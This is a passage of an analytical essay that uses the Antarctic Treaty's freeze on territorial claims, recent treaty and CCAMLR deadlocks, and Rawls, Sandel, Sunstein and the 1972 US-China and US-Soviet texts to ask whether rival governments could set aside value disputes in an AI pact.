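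Press and Arpi count seven states that responded formally to the Antarctic data, including the United States. In a note of 3 December 2004, listed on the page of the United Nations' Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS), the United States repeated that it recognized no claims in Antarctica, and it welcomed Australia's request. Norway made the same request in 2009. New Zealand, Britain and France instead left Antarctica out of their filings and reserved the right to add it later.

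Argentina went further in April 2009, when it filed evidence that included the seabed off its Antarctic sector and did not ask the commission to leave that part aside. Britain objected because it claims much of the same coast, and several states that recognize no claims also objected. Under its rules, the commission cannot examine a disputed area unless every state in the dispute agrees, and it declined to consider the Antarctic part.

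The commission has therefore not examined Antarctic evidence from any of the claimants that filed. Some of it is in New York and the rest has yet to be sent, and "for the time being" has no end date. This outcome depended on more than Article IV. Australia and Norway held back voluntarily, but Argentina did not, and a rule of the commission, which is outside the Antarctic system, stopped its filing from going further. If the commission had been willing to rule on disputed seabed, the parties would have faced an official map of an Antarctic shelf that named a coastal state.

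In 2012 Australia proclaimed the limits of its continental shelf elsewhere, and some commentators accused it of making new Antarctic claims. The Conversation's *Australia's extended continental shelf and Antarctica* (2012) argued that it had not. The question is awkward partly because islands north of 60° south, some of which have undisputed owners, can have a shelf that extends into the treaty area.

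### Hiroshima and Hobart

The whaling case and the seabed filings both raised questions of ownership, which governments found a way to avoid. They have had much less success lately with questions that have little to do with ownership.

The Consultative Parties met in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026. Their most prominent proposal was to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, which would have allowed restrictions on the ships and tourists that disturb it. The penguins breed on sea ice, which now breaks up earlier in the year. In April the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed them as endangered. According to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), an overwhelming majority supported the proposal and pointed out that it followed guidelines the parties' environmental committee had adopted.

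China and Russia blocked the emperor penguin designation. The Japanese chairman, Hideki Uyama, told reporters that China had "strongly opposed" it and that Russia had sided with China. The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) reports that China accepted that the species was at risk but called the step premature and wanted alternatives. The objection has some merit, because the main threat is warming and no rule about tour ships will stop the ice melting. But China did not show that the other parties had misapplied the guidelines, and it had opposed the same proposal before. Kobe University's *46 ATCM現地調査報告* (2024), a field report on the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, had already attributed the lack of progress on penguins and plastics to Chinese and Russian opposition.

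The meeting also failed to agree on requests by Canada, Belarus and Turkey to become Consultative Parties, a status that requires every existing Consultative Party to agree that the applicant has done enough research. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) explains that China and Russia have blocked Canada, and Ukraine has blocked Belarus. Western European governments had also opposed Belarus in Kochi, citing the political situation. Ukraine backed Canada and Turkey in Hiroshima, according to the Odessa Journal. The vetoes come from both sides and have little to do with the applicants' research records.

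Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set two Consultative Parties against each other in war for the second time. Delegates had kept the first, the 1982 Falklands War, out of the meetings. After 2022, Press and Arpi write, delegates walked out and governments made formal protests for the first time in the treaty's history. In Hiroshima the Ukrainian delegation demanded the release of a scientist it said Russia was holding, and the Russians disputed the accusation. The scientist was presumably Dr Pshenychnov, a long-standing member of Ukraine's delegation to the commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. CCC Chile, a conservation group, reports that he was arrested in Crimea a few weeks before that commission's 2025 meeting.

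Russia's war in Ukraine has caused more trouble in the treaty meetings than the Falklands War did in 1982, even though only the earlier war was between countries with a territorial dispute in Antarctica. Freezing the claims is therefore not enough to keep outside conflicts out of the meetings. Article IV stops governments from using Antarctic activity to support or deny territorial claims, but it doesn't stop them from raising other grievances.

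The fishing commission, CCAMLR (the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources), works under a 1980 convention that has its own freeze clause. It has 27 members, including the European Union, and also decides by consensus. In 2009 it promised a network of marine reserves. It created one near the South Orkney Islands that year and another in the Ross Sea in 2016. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that the commission's October 2026 meeting in Hobart was the tenth in a row to end without a new reserve.

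The main proposal in Hobart would have protected 456,000 square kilometres of sea near the Antarctic Peninsula, an area about the size of Sweden. According to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026), China and Russia blocked it again. Fishing fleets catch most Antarctic krill in the same waters. Penguins, seals and whales eat these small crustaceans, and companies turn them into fish feed and omega-3 supplements.

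Argentina and Chile sponsored this proposal. In the 1940s each regarded the other's bases on the Peninsula as trespassing, and both still claim the coast that the reserve would adjoin. A joint reserve would have been very difficult before 1961, since either government could have treated the other's signature as an admission about sovereignty. So the freeze was working well in this negotiation, even though the commission could not reach a decision.

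Press and Arpi think that the objections behind the vetoes, though framed as scientific, mostly reflect a wish for access to marine resources and a fear of setting precedents for other seas. Press formerly ran Australia's Antarctic programme, and Australia sponsors one of the blocked reserves. Russia's fisheries research institute, whose account appeared on the trade news site Fishnews, says that nobody has shown that fishing is harming the ecosystem. It also complains that the Peninsula plan would cut catches from January to April, the best months, and push ships onto poorer grounds. This last objection is economic but honest, and some version of it would come up in any fishery.

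China has also begun to make its own proposals. In Hobart it offered a reserve in what it calls the Cosmonauts Sea, and it asked the commission to redefine reserves as smaller, temporary and open to some fishing. Walters (2026), in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, reports that these changes mirror ones Russia has pushed. China may want a compromise, or it may want a definition under which a reserve restricts very little. The talks that members agreed to hold before the next meeting should give some indication of which.

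### What a veto protects

Press and Arpi describe consensus as the absence of a formal objection and argue that repeated vetoes by a small minority undermine the law the parties have built up.

Vetoes have been useful too. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, the Consultative Parties adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, which angered several other governments, and it never came into force. Within about two years the parties had negotiated the environmental protocol that bans mining. Most people now regard the ban as one of the system's great successes, and it began with that refusal. Australia and France were also willing to negotiate a replacement, and that willingness has been missing over the past decade.

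Whether a veto does harm depends largely on what happens when members fail to agree. The krill fishery has had two rules that differ in this way. One caps the catch in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean at 620,000 tonnes a year, about a ninth of the 5.61 million tonnes that the commission's scientists have calculated as sustainable. It stays in force until members agree on something else, so the countries that want to catch more cannot remove it alone. The other rule spread the 620,000 tonnes across several areas so that ships would not take it all from the same feeding grounds. It had to be renewed, but China and Russia refused in 2024, and it lapsed (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024, *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*).

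| Matter | Outcome | What applies without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Special protection for emperor penguins | Blocked by China and Russia | Existing general protection |
| Consultative status for Canada | Blocked by China and Russia | Canada attends without a veto |
| Consultative status for Belarus | Blocked by Ukraine | Belarus attends without a veto |
| Reserve off the Peninsula | Blocked by China and Russia | Fishing continues |
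| Spreading the krill catch | Renewal blocked by China and Russia | The rule lapsed in 2024 |
| Larger krill catch, proposed by Norway | No consensus | The cap of 620,000 tonnes stays |

In both 2025 and 2026, ships reached the cap early and the commission closed the season in August. In 2009 they caught about 126,000 tonnes.

Like the cap, the freeze continues without renewal. Article IV has no expiry date, so a government that wanted to change it would have to persuade every other Consultative Party. The mining ban has no expiry date either, although many people believe it ends in 2048. But the Ross Sea reserve comes up for review in 2052, 35 years after it took effect, and a single objection could then prevent its extension. The consensus rule that has stopped the parties from protecting penguins therefore also helps protect the freeze.

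The parties still agree on some matters. In Hiroshima they created two small protected areas on land, one proposed by Ukraine, and revised the management plans for thirteen others. They asked governments to do better at filing the required information about their activities, and welcomed the report on the American inspections in January. The minutes came out within a month, which Walters (2026), in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, thinks may be a record. The decisions were useful, but none required an objecting government to give up much.

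### New stations, seismic surveys and American cuts

China opened its fifth Antarctic station, on Inexpressible Island, in 2024 and is planning a sixth. Press and Arpi report that it has also announced a research facility in unclaimed Marie Byrd Land. In the 1950s other governments might have rushed to build stations beside it to protect their positions, but under the freeze none has announced plans to do so.

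The United States has been doing less in Antarctica. It withdrew its last research ship from the Southern Ocean in 2025 because of budget cuts, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Press and Arpi also mention cuts to research, logistics and field support, though the United States has announced new icebreakers for its Coast Guard. It has seven stations and other facilities in Antarctica, compared with eleven for Russia, thirteen for Argentina and fourteen for Chile. Under the freeze, these cuts do not weaken its legal position, but they may reduce its influence. Press and Arpi think that China already dominates some of the treaty's decision-making, partly because of its research and presence on the ice.

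The number of stations a country runs can be a misleading measure of its influence. Argentina and Chile have the most, but neither leads Antarctic science or dominates the meetings. Extra stations don't give a country extra vetoes. They probably give it the ability to set the agenda, through scientists on committees and data that others need, but that is much harder to measure.

Russian seismic surveys put more pressure on the mining ban than on the freeze. Press and Arpi accept that surveying is not extraction, though they think it may undermine the spirit of the protocol. Even if Russia found a large oil field, Article IV would prevent the discovery from supporting a claim to the seabed above it. But a government that knew where the oil was would have more reason to want the rules changed. Anna Wahlin, a co-chair of the international committee that coordinates Antarctic science, told the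 AFP news agency that large maps of oil, gold and other resources hang in China's polar research offices. Plenty of geological institutes have similar maps, so these are evidence of China's interest but not strong evidence of its intentions.

### Five explanations for durability

Writers on Antarctica usually give Article IV much of the credit for the treaty's survival. *National Encounters with the International Court of Justice*, for instance, describes the agreement to disagree as the basis of one of the world's most successful regimes. The treaty may also have lasted because nobody wanted the place enough to fight for it. The Australian Naval Institute's *Has Australia's Antarctic Shelf claim been shelved forever?* calls the mainland "a strangely low-stakes environment", and living there is expensive. The consensus rule may have helped too, since no party ever has to leave to avoid being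 outvoted. Finally, the arrangement suited both Washington and Moscow, and smaller states had little chance of overturning it.

In the station game, a state should build a station for the sake of title only if *pV* is greater than *C*, where *V* is what the title is worth, *C* is the cost of the station and *p* is the chance that anyone will count it as evidence. Article IV lowers *p*, poor land lowers *V*, and a harsh climate raises *C*. Each makes building for title less attractive, so the fact that states have stopped competing is not enough to show which one is responsible.

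With the earlier figures, the threshold for *p* was 0.6. If somebody found minerals that raised the value of the title from 5 to 30, the threshold would fall to 0.1. A government that thought there was a one-in-five chance of the freeze collapsing would ignore the title before the discovery and compete for it after, even if its confidence in Article IV hadn't changed. So a freeze that holds over poor land may not hold over rich land, which is a worry for anyone who wants to copy it for AI.

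Separating the explanations requires cases in which one factor changed and the others stayed roughly the same. The most obvious is the Antarctic Peninsula before and after 1961. It was no richer or warmer in 1952 than in 1982, yet states risked violence over it in 1952 and not in 1982. Low value and high cost cannot explain that difference. But consensus and superpower agreement arrived in the same treaty as Article IV, so the comparison is evidence for the treaty as a whole, not for Article IV alone. The two clashes involving force also came in 1952 and 1953, several years before any freeze, and the rivals may already have been growing more careful.

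The scientists' informal understanding during the Geophysical Year held without a treaty, a consensus rule or a right of inspection. This is some evidence that a freeze can work without the treaty's other parts, at least for a short time and among governments that expect it to end.

I find the islands just outside the treaty area the most informative comparison.

Southern Thule and South Georgia are remote, cold and nearly empty, much like the Antarctic Peninsula, and Britain and Argentina disputed all three. The treaty's freeze applies only south of 60° south, so it did not cover these islands, where a station could still support a claim. Argentina quietly put one on Southern Thule in 1976, as states had once done on the Peninsula, and the two countries fought over South Georgia in 1982. The islands and the Peninsula were similar in value and cost. The comparison is imperfect because Argentina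 regarded the islands as part of its dispute over the Falklands, where people live and national feeling ran much higher. Even so, the difference in outcomes is hard to explain by climate alone.

Krill catches in the Southern Ocean have grown nearly fivefold since 2009, and countries disagree bitterly over them, but not along the old territorial lines. Argentina and Chile work together, Norway, a claimant, wants a larger catch, and the main opponents of new marine reserves, China and Russia, claim no territory. As the stakes rose, the parties became worse at making rules, yet nobody revived the argument over ownership. This suggests that Article IV has helped the freeze hold, and that low stakes are not the whole explanation. The evidence is limited, though, because krill is worth far less than a large oil field would be, and countries can catch it without owning the coast.

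The consensus requirement explains only part of the treaty's durability. Press and Arpi doubt that governments could negotiate provisions as strong as the treaty's today. If they are right, the treaty has lasted partly through inertia, because parties keep rules they would no longer agree to write when changing them requires everyone's consent. But inertia cannot explain why governments obey a rule when they would gain by breaking it, and a veto does not stop a state from ignoring the freeze.

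British and Argentine cabinet and naval papers from 1982 may show whether anybody proposed action south of 60° and why others rejected it. If officials cited the treaty, that would support the legal explanation. If they cited sea ice and a shortage of ships, the Falklands War would be a much weaker test of the treaty. If they cited the likely reaction in Washington, superpower interest would look like a more important reason for the restraint.

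The idea that superpower interest sustains the freeze is also about to be tested. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 did not affect the freeze, but the United States remained strong in Antarctica throughout. If American activity keeps shrinking while China builds in Marie Byrd Land, and governments still treat that land as unclaimed, that will show the freeze can hold without an American counterweight. If other states begin to prepare claims, the freeze probably depended on American power all along.

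## Whether a dispute over values can be set aside like a dispute over territory

If the freeze on Antarctic claims turns out to have rested on American power, it would fit the philosopher John Rawls's account of a modus vivendi. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) gives a treaty between two rival states as the typical case. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would be against its interests, partly because it would lose its reputation for honouring treaties. But both remain ready to pursue their aims at the other's expense, and may do so when circumstances change.

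Rawls thought that a society needs a more stable basis than a freeze like the Antarctic Treaty's. Some of his critics doubt that people should set aside their deepest disagreements at all.

### Keeping an agreement from interest or from principle

Rawls's sturdier alternative is an overlapping consensus, in which each party accepts shared principles on its own moral grounds. In his main example, three kinds of citizen support the same basic liberties. The first has a religious faith that teaches toleration, and the second follows a general moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no such system but thinks the political values behind the liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three would still support the liberties if people who shared their outlook came to dominate the country.

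Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so only because neither side could win, and either would have stopped if it gained the power to win.

Invented figures make the test more exact. Two parties share something worth 10 and get 5 each under their agreement. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side loses 4 in the fighting. A party with a chance *s* of winning expects 10*s* − 4 from a fight, so it keeps the agreement as long as *s* is no more than 0.9. If both parties value what they share twice as much, at 20, the limit falls to 0.7. A modus vivendi can therefore survive larger shifts in power when the parties care less about the dispute.

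A party may also put a value *m* on keeping the agreement for its own sake. To stop it from fighting even when it is certain to win, *m* must be at least 1 in the first case and 6 in the second. Rawls would not have measured commitment to principle this way, but an overlapping consensus does require every party's *m* to be high enough that the party would keep the agreement however powerful it was.

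Rawls was writing about constitutional democracies, whose citizens share some political ideas even when they disagree about religion, and he left relations between states for later. The American and Chinese governments have much less in common, so an AI pact between them would almost certainly be a modus vivendi. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 2001) calls a conception of justice "political in the wrong way" when it is framed as a workable compromise between existing interests. Negotiators of an AI pact would welcome such a compromise, and Rawls's criticism concerns the foundations of a constitution, not treaties. But his warning that a modus vivendi may not survive a shift in power applies to both.

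The British philosopher John Gray thinks that a modus vivendi is good enough even within a society. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that some human goods conflict, that reason cannot rank them, and that people can therefore live well in ways that exclude one another. He thinks politics should look for terms on which different ways of life can coexist, and that these terms don't need to rest on agreed principles of justice. He holds every regime to some minimum standards, but doesn't think they require liberal democracy. Gray and Rawls would probably describe an AI pact in the same way but disagree about whether to regret it.

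Rawls also thought that a modus vivendi could turn into something better. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war, and over generations many came to value it. He thought this could happen because most people rarely work out whether a political arrangement fits their religion or philosophy, so they can come to appreciate the arrangement first. If they later notice a conflict, they may adjust the doctrine rather than reject the arrangement.

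Governments seem to value the Antarctic Treaty, perhaps through something like the mechanism Rawls describes, but they have not given up their territorial claims. Argentina and Chile now sponsor a marine reserve together, yet both still teach their citizens that their Antarctic sectors belong to them. Rawls's mechanism also works through people who grow up under shared institutions, and citizens of rival states do not.

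### Agreeing on results without agreeing on reasons

Rawls looked for agreement on principles among people who disagree about the foundations of those principles. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argued that participants in legal disputes instead try to agree on an outcome and a fairly narrow explanation of it, without agreeing on fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For instance, two judges might both hold a police search unlawful, one because she values privacy and the other because he distrusts officials. They can base their ruling on the missing warrant alone.

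Antarctica fits Sunstein's account better than Rawls's. Australia and the United States both accept an American laboratory in the Australian sector, for incompatible reasons.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who worry about far more powerful future systems. They recommend such an agreement when people share an urgent practical problem and are unlikely to resolve their disagreement soon.

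The researchers suggest four subjects: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from opaque systems that shape their behaviour. Agreement on the last two depends heavily on who the parties are. The researchers mostly agree on what disinformation is and which kinds of control are sinister, but governments with opposed political systems do not, and one government may regard another's information policy as something the agreement should prevent.

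Stix and Maas identify several weaknesses in agreements that set aside disputes over values. The parties have not examined their differences, so they may not know where their agreement stops, and it can break down suddenly when a new question arises. The agreement is a stopgap, and reaching it early may cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. The parties may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because the parties neither debate their principles nor get a working policy. They propose tying each agreement to specific actions.

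Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* and reject the expectation that people will ever agree on values. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They think much AI safety work assumes that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one ethics, an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They propose instead to manage conflict through conventions, courts, negotiation and many overlapping centres of authority, and to let communities shape the norms of the AI systems they use.

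Leibo and colleagues' evidence is that some disagreements persist even when people have more education and information, and that diverse societies hold together anyway. This supports the claim that people can cooperate without shared values, but it is weaker support for an agreement between states, because most of the examples, such as traffic laws and legislatures, come from inside a state. Leibo and colleagues list several reasons people obey rules they dislike: they accept the procedure as legitimate, the state forces them, they benefit, or they are used to it. No higher authority can force the United States or China to do anything, so an AI pact would have to rely on the other reasons.

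Leibo and colleagues also doubt that there is a sharp line between fact and opinion, since standards of evidence vary between cultures. An AI pact could not work with much of that doubt, because inspectors from both sides would have to agree on how many chips a building holds. But Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those rooted in incompatible values, and a pact could cover only matters where better information would help.

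### Sandel's objection

The American philosopher Michael Sandel thinks that people cannot always reasonably set a moral disagreement aside. His *Political Liberalism* (1994) reviews John Rawls's 1993 book of the same name, which developed the idea of an overlapping consensus. Rawls asked citizens to leave their moral and religious convictions out of decisions about basic rights, because they will never all share those convictions and they need to cooperate on terms of mutual respect. Sandel agreed that such cooperation is important, but asked what guarantees that it always outweighs whatever a moral or religious conviction might demand.

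Rawls could have guaranteed that no moral conviction would outweigh political values by holding that no such conviction is true. But he had chosen not to judge whether they were true, because he wanted believers of every kind to accept his theory. Some of the convictions may therefore be true, and a true one might support values important enough to "burst the brackets", as Sandel put it. Rawls could also have replied that moral convictions and political values govern different parts of life. Sandel answered that they would then never conflict, and Rawls would not have needed to say that political values normally outweigh the others.

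The first of Sandel's two examples is abortion, where many liberals argue that the state should take no position on when human life begins and should leave each woman to decide. Sandel argued that if the Catholic Church is right that abortion is morally equivalent to murder, it is hard to see why toleration and women's equality should prevail. He believed that there is a relevant moral difference between an early abortion and killing a child, but he held that a defender of abortion rights has to argue for that difference and cannot claim to be neutral about it.

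His other example is the 1858 debates over slavery between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, rival candidates for the Senate in Illinois. Douglas wanted the settlers of each western territory to decide whether to allow slavery, a policy known as popular sovereignty. He argued that Americans would never agree on whether slavery was wrong, and that putting federal power behind either side risked civil war. For political purposes, he said, he did not care whether settlers voted slavery up or down.

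Lincoln replied that a person could be neutral about slavery only if he saw nothing wrong in it. If slavery is wrong, he argued, nobody has a right to choose it, even by vote. Douglas's neutrality therefore assumed an answer to the question he claimed to leave open. Sandel concluded from this that, at least for grave moral questions, whether it is reasonable to set a question aside depends partly on what the right answer is.

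The argument applies closely to what Leibo and colleagues propose. Letting each community shape its own AI systems resembles letting each territory decide about slavery, and it raises the same problem of who decides for the community and what happens to members whom the decision harms. They write that their approach does not mean "anything goes", and they expect communities to respect wider constraints, including a general condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, but somebody still has to decide which acts count as extreme.

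Rawls set aside disagreements about the good life in order to agree about justice, but Sandel's further objection is that people disagree about justice too. His examples include taxes, immigration, hate speech and capital punishment. The objection matters more for states than for citizens, because disputes between governments over AI values mostly concern questions of justice, such as free speech, state authority and individual rights. Rawls expected the citizens in his theory to agree on these questions, but the American and Chinese governments disagree on them.

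### The liberal replies

In 1987, Rawls wrote that nobody should take a question off the political agenda merely because it causes conflict, and that a conception of justice has to show which questions can be removed. Equal basic liberties take slavery off the agenda by prohibiting it, so no later majority can bring it back. Stephen Douglas wanted to take slavery off the national agenda by letting local majorities permit it. In a later essay, Rawls discussed the Lincoln-Douglas debates and held that Lincoln's position was reasonable and Douglas's was not, because rejecting slavery secures equal basic liberties.

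Sandel had expected this kind of answer. Rawls drew his principles from ideas already present in a democracy's political culture, and Sandel agreed that American culture today gives ample grounds for condemning slavery. In 1858 it gave much weaker ones. The Constitution counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when it allotted seats in Congress and required the return of people who escaped slavery. The Supreme Court had recently ruled, in the Dred Scott case, that African Americans were not citizens. Douglas could argue with some plausibility that the signers of the Declaration of Independence had been claiming freedom from Britain for the colonists, not equality for their slaves. A liberal who relied on the political culture of 1858 would struggle to explain why Lincoln was right.

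Another reply is that people can oppose enforcing a doctrine without settling whether it is true. In his 2001 book, Rawls discussed the doctrine that there is no salvation outside the church. A citizen can call it unreasonable to impose this doctrine through state power, which belongs equally to all citizens, without calling the doctrine false. She can also hold her own beliefs to be true and still think it wrong to enforce them.

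This is a good answer to a church that wants to use the police. It also seems to condemn slavery, since slaveholders depended on the state's force. But it protects people who have an equal share in political power, and Douglas argued on the assumption that slaves had none. The liberal has to say that they were entitled to one, which is a moral judgement about the question in dispute. Rawls accepted that we may sometimes have to assert part of the doctrine we had hoped to leave out, and wrote that we should then assert no more than we need.

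Sandel is right that some moral judgement has to come first, and Gray seems to concede this by applying minimum standards to every regime. But this weakens the case for bracketing less than it might appear. Lincoln himself was not an abolitionist. He wanted to keep slavery out of the territories but was prepared, at that time, to leave it alone in the states that already had it. He therefore set part of the question aside while insisting that the government treat slavery as a wrong.

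### Three questions

None of these writers gives a method for telling in advance which disputes parties can set aside, but their arguments suggest three questions. The first is whether the parties can act on the agreed matter without acting on the disputed one, as Sunstein's judges can when they rule on a warrant. The second is whether law can cancel the effect of the parties' conduct on the dispute, as Article IV does for Antarctic title. The third is whether silence leaves one side's position in force, as Lincoln thought Douglas's silence did.

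| Question | Slavery in the territories | Title to Antarctica | Political values in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the parties act on the agreed matter alone? | No | Mostly | On matters they can measure |
| Can law cancel the effect of their conduct? | No | Yes | Only what the conduct implies |
| Does silence leave one side's position in force? | Yes | On access, but not on title | Often |

Douglas's policy fares worst on every question. Congress could not organise a territory without either letting slaveholders bring slaves there or keeping them out, so it had no separate matter to agree on while setting slavery aside. Its silence was not neutral either, because Douglas's law repealed the ban on slavery that a compromise of 1820 had imposed in the Nebraska territory, which the law split into Kansas and Nebraska, as The New York Review of Books recounts. He hoped to take a disruptive question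 out of national politics, but the law made people angrier.

Douglas's law also gave both sides a reason to send settlers to Kansas, because the settlers' votes would decide whether it had slavery. The two groups were soon killing each other. Under Article IV, by contrast, a government cannot strengthen its claim to land by building a station there while the treaty is in force.

### Territorial title

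The parties to the Antarctic Treaty can do most of what they agreed to do without deciding who owns the land. Barometer readings, for example, don't depend on ownership. The exceptions are activities that normally need an owner's permission or a sovereign's courts, such as mining and criminal trials, and the parties had to deal with these one by one.

Law can prevent a country's conduct from affecting its title to territory because title is a legal status, and the governments that recognise it can agree on what evidence to ignore. A new station may still bring the country that owns it influence or useful data, but neither gives that country title to the land.

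The treaty does not award the land to anyone, but in practice it favours the countries that reject the claims. Scientists from any country may work in Australia's sector without asking permission, roughly as they could if nobody owned it. This disadvantage to the claimants is reversible, at least on paper, because the land and their legal case for owning it would both outlast the treaty.

### Political values

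Whether governments can act together on AI while setting aside their dispute over values depends on how they describe the common task. Leibo and colleagues point out that even a goal that sounds neutral, such as preventing human extinction, forces choices once someone defines it precisely enough to act on. People must decide which near-term sacrifices are acceptable, which parts of human life to preserve and whose idea of a good future to protect. Leibo and colleagues also think that supposedly neutral principles carry assumptions from the moral tradition of whoever wrote them.

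Their warning can be reconciled with Stix and Maas's advice to make agreements as concrete as possible, provided the parties make the right things concrete. Governments bring their values into an agreement when they spell out an aim, such as safety or human welfare, but mostly avoid doing so when they specify a quantity, such as the number of chips in a building or the length of notice before a training run. Sunstein's advice to become more particular therefore helps only if both sides would count the particulars in the same way. A choice of quantity can still favour one side, but arms negotiators know how to handle disputes about advantage.

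Law can cancel only some of the effects that conduct has on a dispute over values. If a government signs an AI pact with a state whose censorship it condemns, critics may say that it has accepted the censorship, and the other state may later cite the signature as proof. A non-prejudice clause can address this because the parties can agree on what a signature, an inspector's report or a joint statement means.

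An agreement can declare that an AI system's conduct has no legal effect, but it can't cancel the effect on the people who use the system. If millions of people put their questions to a model that avoids certain subjects, some of them will never learn about those subjects. A model that slants its answers in a way the Chinese government would call ideological would also influence its users despite such a declaration. A dispute over political values concerns what people may say, read and believe, and what AI systems do changes those things directly. An Antarctic claimant wanted its huts to support its claim in court, and a treaty could deny them legal effect. A government that spreads its values through AI is trying to persuade the public, or to keep some arguments from reaching it, and it can succeed without a court recognising the result.

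The parties may also find it hard to record the positions they are setting aside. The twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty each had a known position on one question, territorial claims. Governments' views on which values AI should serve are spread over laws, procurement rules and speeches, and they change with elections and party congresses. Negotiators could probably write a clause that preserves every party's position on free expression, but a rule for deciding whether a new law expresses an old position or expands it would be much harder to write.

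An AI pact that set aside a dispute over values would usually leave each government's existing practice in place at home. This favors governments that believe each state should decide such matters for itself over those that believe individuals have rights against every state. Leaving the question to each state is one of the positions in the dispute, just as letting each territory decide on slavery was one of the positions in the American debate of 1858.

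One reason the loss might still be acceptable is that the United States does not govern China, whereas Congress governed the territories and could have kept slavery out of them. Chinese censorship would continue without a pact, so a pact that doesn't mention it leaves nobody worse off unless its terms give the censors something they lacked. Douglas's law, by contrast, removed a protection that already existed. Governments should therefore compare a pact that omits censorship with having no pact, not with the pact they would have liked.

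The other reason is that a government can leave a subject out of a treaty and still talk about it elsewhere. Lincoln complained that Douglas expected Americans to "quit talking about" slavery, the thing they cared about most. The Antarctic Treaty imposes no such rule. Argentina still asserts its sovereignty there, and the United States still repeats that it recognises no claims. If the parties to an AI pact remained free to condemn each other's rules and refuse each other's models, the objecting side would give up far less by signing than if the other government could treat criticism as a breach.

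## Agreements between ideological rivals that left values aside

Governments have often made agreements with ideological opponents while continuing to condemn them, and have handled the disagreement in several ways. In 1972 the United States negotiated a joint text with each of its two main communist rivals, China in February and the Soviet Union in May. Since 2023 governments have faced a similar problem in drafting texts on AI, most recently in the dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026.

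### Shanghai and Moscow, 1972

When President Nixon went to China, the United States still recognized the rival government in Taiwan. Four months earlier his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had taken a draft communiqué to Beijing that stressed common ground and described disagreements only in general phrases. Kissinger recalls in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, rejected it. Zhou thought hiding the differences would make the document look untruthful, and compared the draft to the sort of text the Soviets would sign without meaning to observe it.

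The Shanghai Communiqué, which the United States and China issued at the end of President Nixon's 1972 visit, states each government's foreign policy separately. The American side declared its support for individual freedom and for its allies in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese side declared that wherever there is oppression there is resistance, and that people want revolution. In the joint paragraphs that follow, the governments acknowledged "essential differences" in their social systems, but agreed that states should respect one another's sovereignty whatever their systems. They added that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region, a statement aimed mainly at the Soviet Union.

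China and the United States also set aside their disagreement over Taiwan. China stated that the island was one of its provinces. The United States said that it "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the strait maintain there is one China. It said it did not challenge this position, but did not say the position was correct. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty similarly protects the American position of not recognizing Australia's claim.

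Recording their positions separately worked well enough for the United States and China to open liaison offices in 1973 and establish full diplomatic relations in 1979, though they still dispute Taiwan's status. But the method depended on exact wording, which translation can change. In the 1979 communiqué the Americans again "acknowledged" the Chinese position, while the Chinese version used *chengren*, a verb closer to "recognize" than the one in the 1972 text. American officials told the Senate that only the English text bound them.

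Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, took the opposite approach in the Basic Principles of Relations, which they signed in Moscow on 29 May 1972. They wrote twelve shared principles and listed no differences. In the first, they agreed that differences in ideology and social systems "are not obstacles" to normal relations. In the second, they promised restraint and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with their aims.

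The American political scientist Alexander George examined this document in *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983) and judged it largely a pseudo-agreement. Soviet leaders valued it as American recognition that their country was an equal power. They also read "peaceful coexistence", a phrase in the first principle, as Soviet doctrine did, to rule out war between the superpowers but allow ideological struggle and support for revolutionary movements. Nixon and Kissinger hoped the promise of restraint would limit that support, but both sides could sign because neither required the other to explain what the words meant.

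Within eighteen months, the United States and the Soviet Union each had grounds to accuse the other of breaking the principles. When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Americans complained that Moscow had not warned them, and Soviet officials later complained that Washington had shut them out of the peace negotiations. Soviet support for Cuban troops in Angola did more damage to relations. In March 1976 President Ford announced that he would stop using the word "détente".

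Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, offered a different reading from George's in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985). He thought Soviet leaders had taken the principles more seriously than Washington did. But he also found that the two governments had never reached a common understanding of them, so the two historians mostly agree about the drafting. The declaration that ideology was no obstacle did little good when people with different ideologies meant different things by "restraint" and "advantage."

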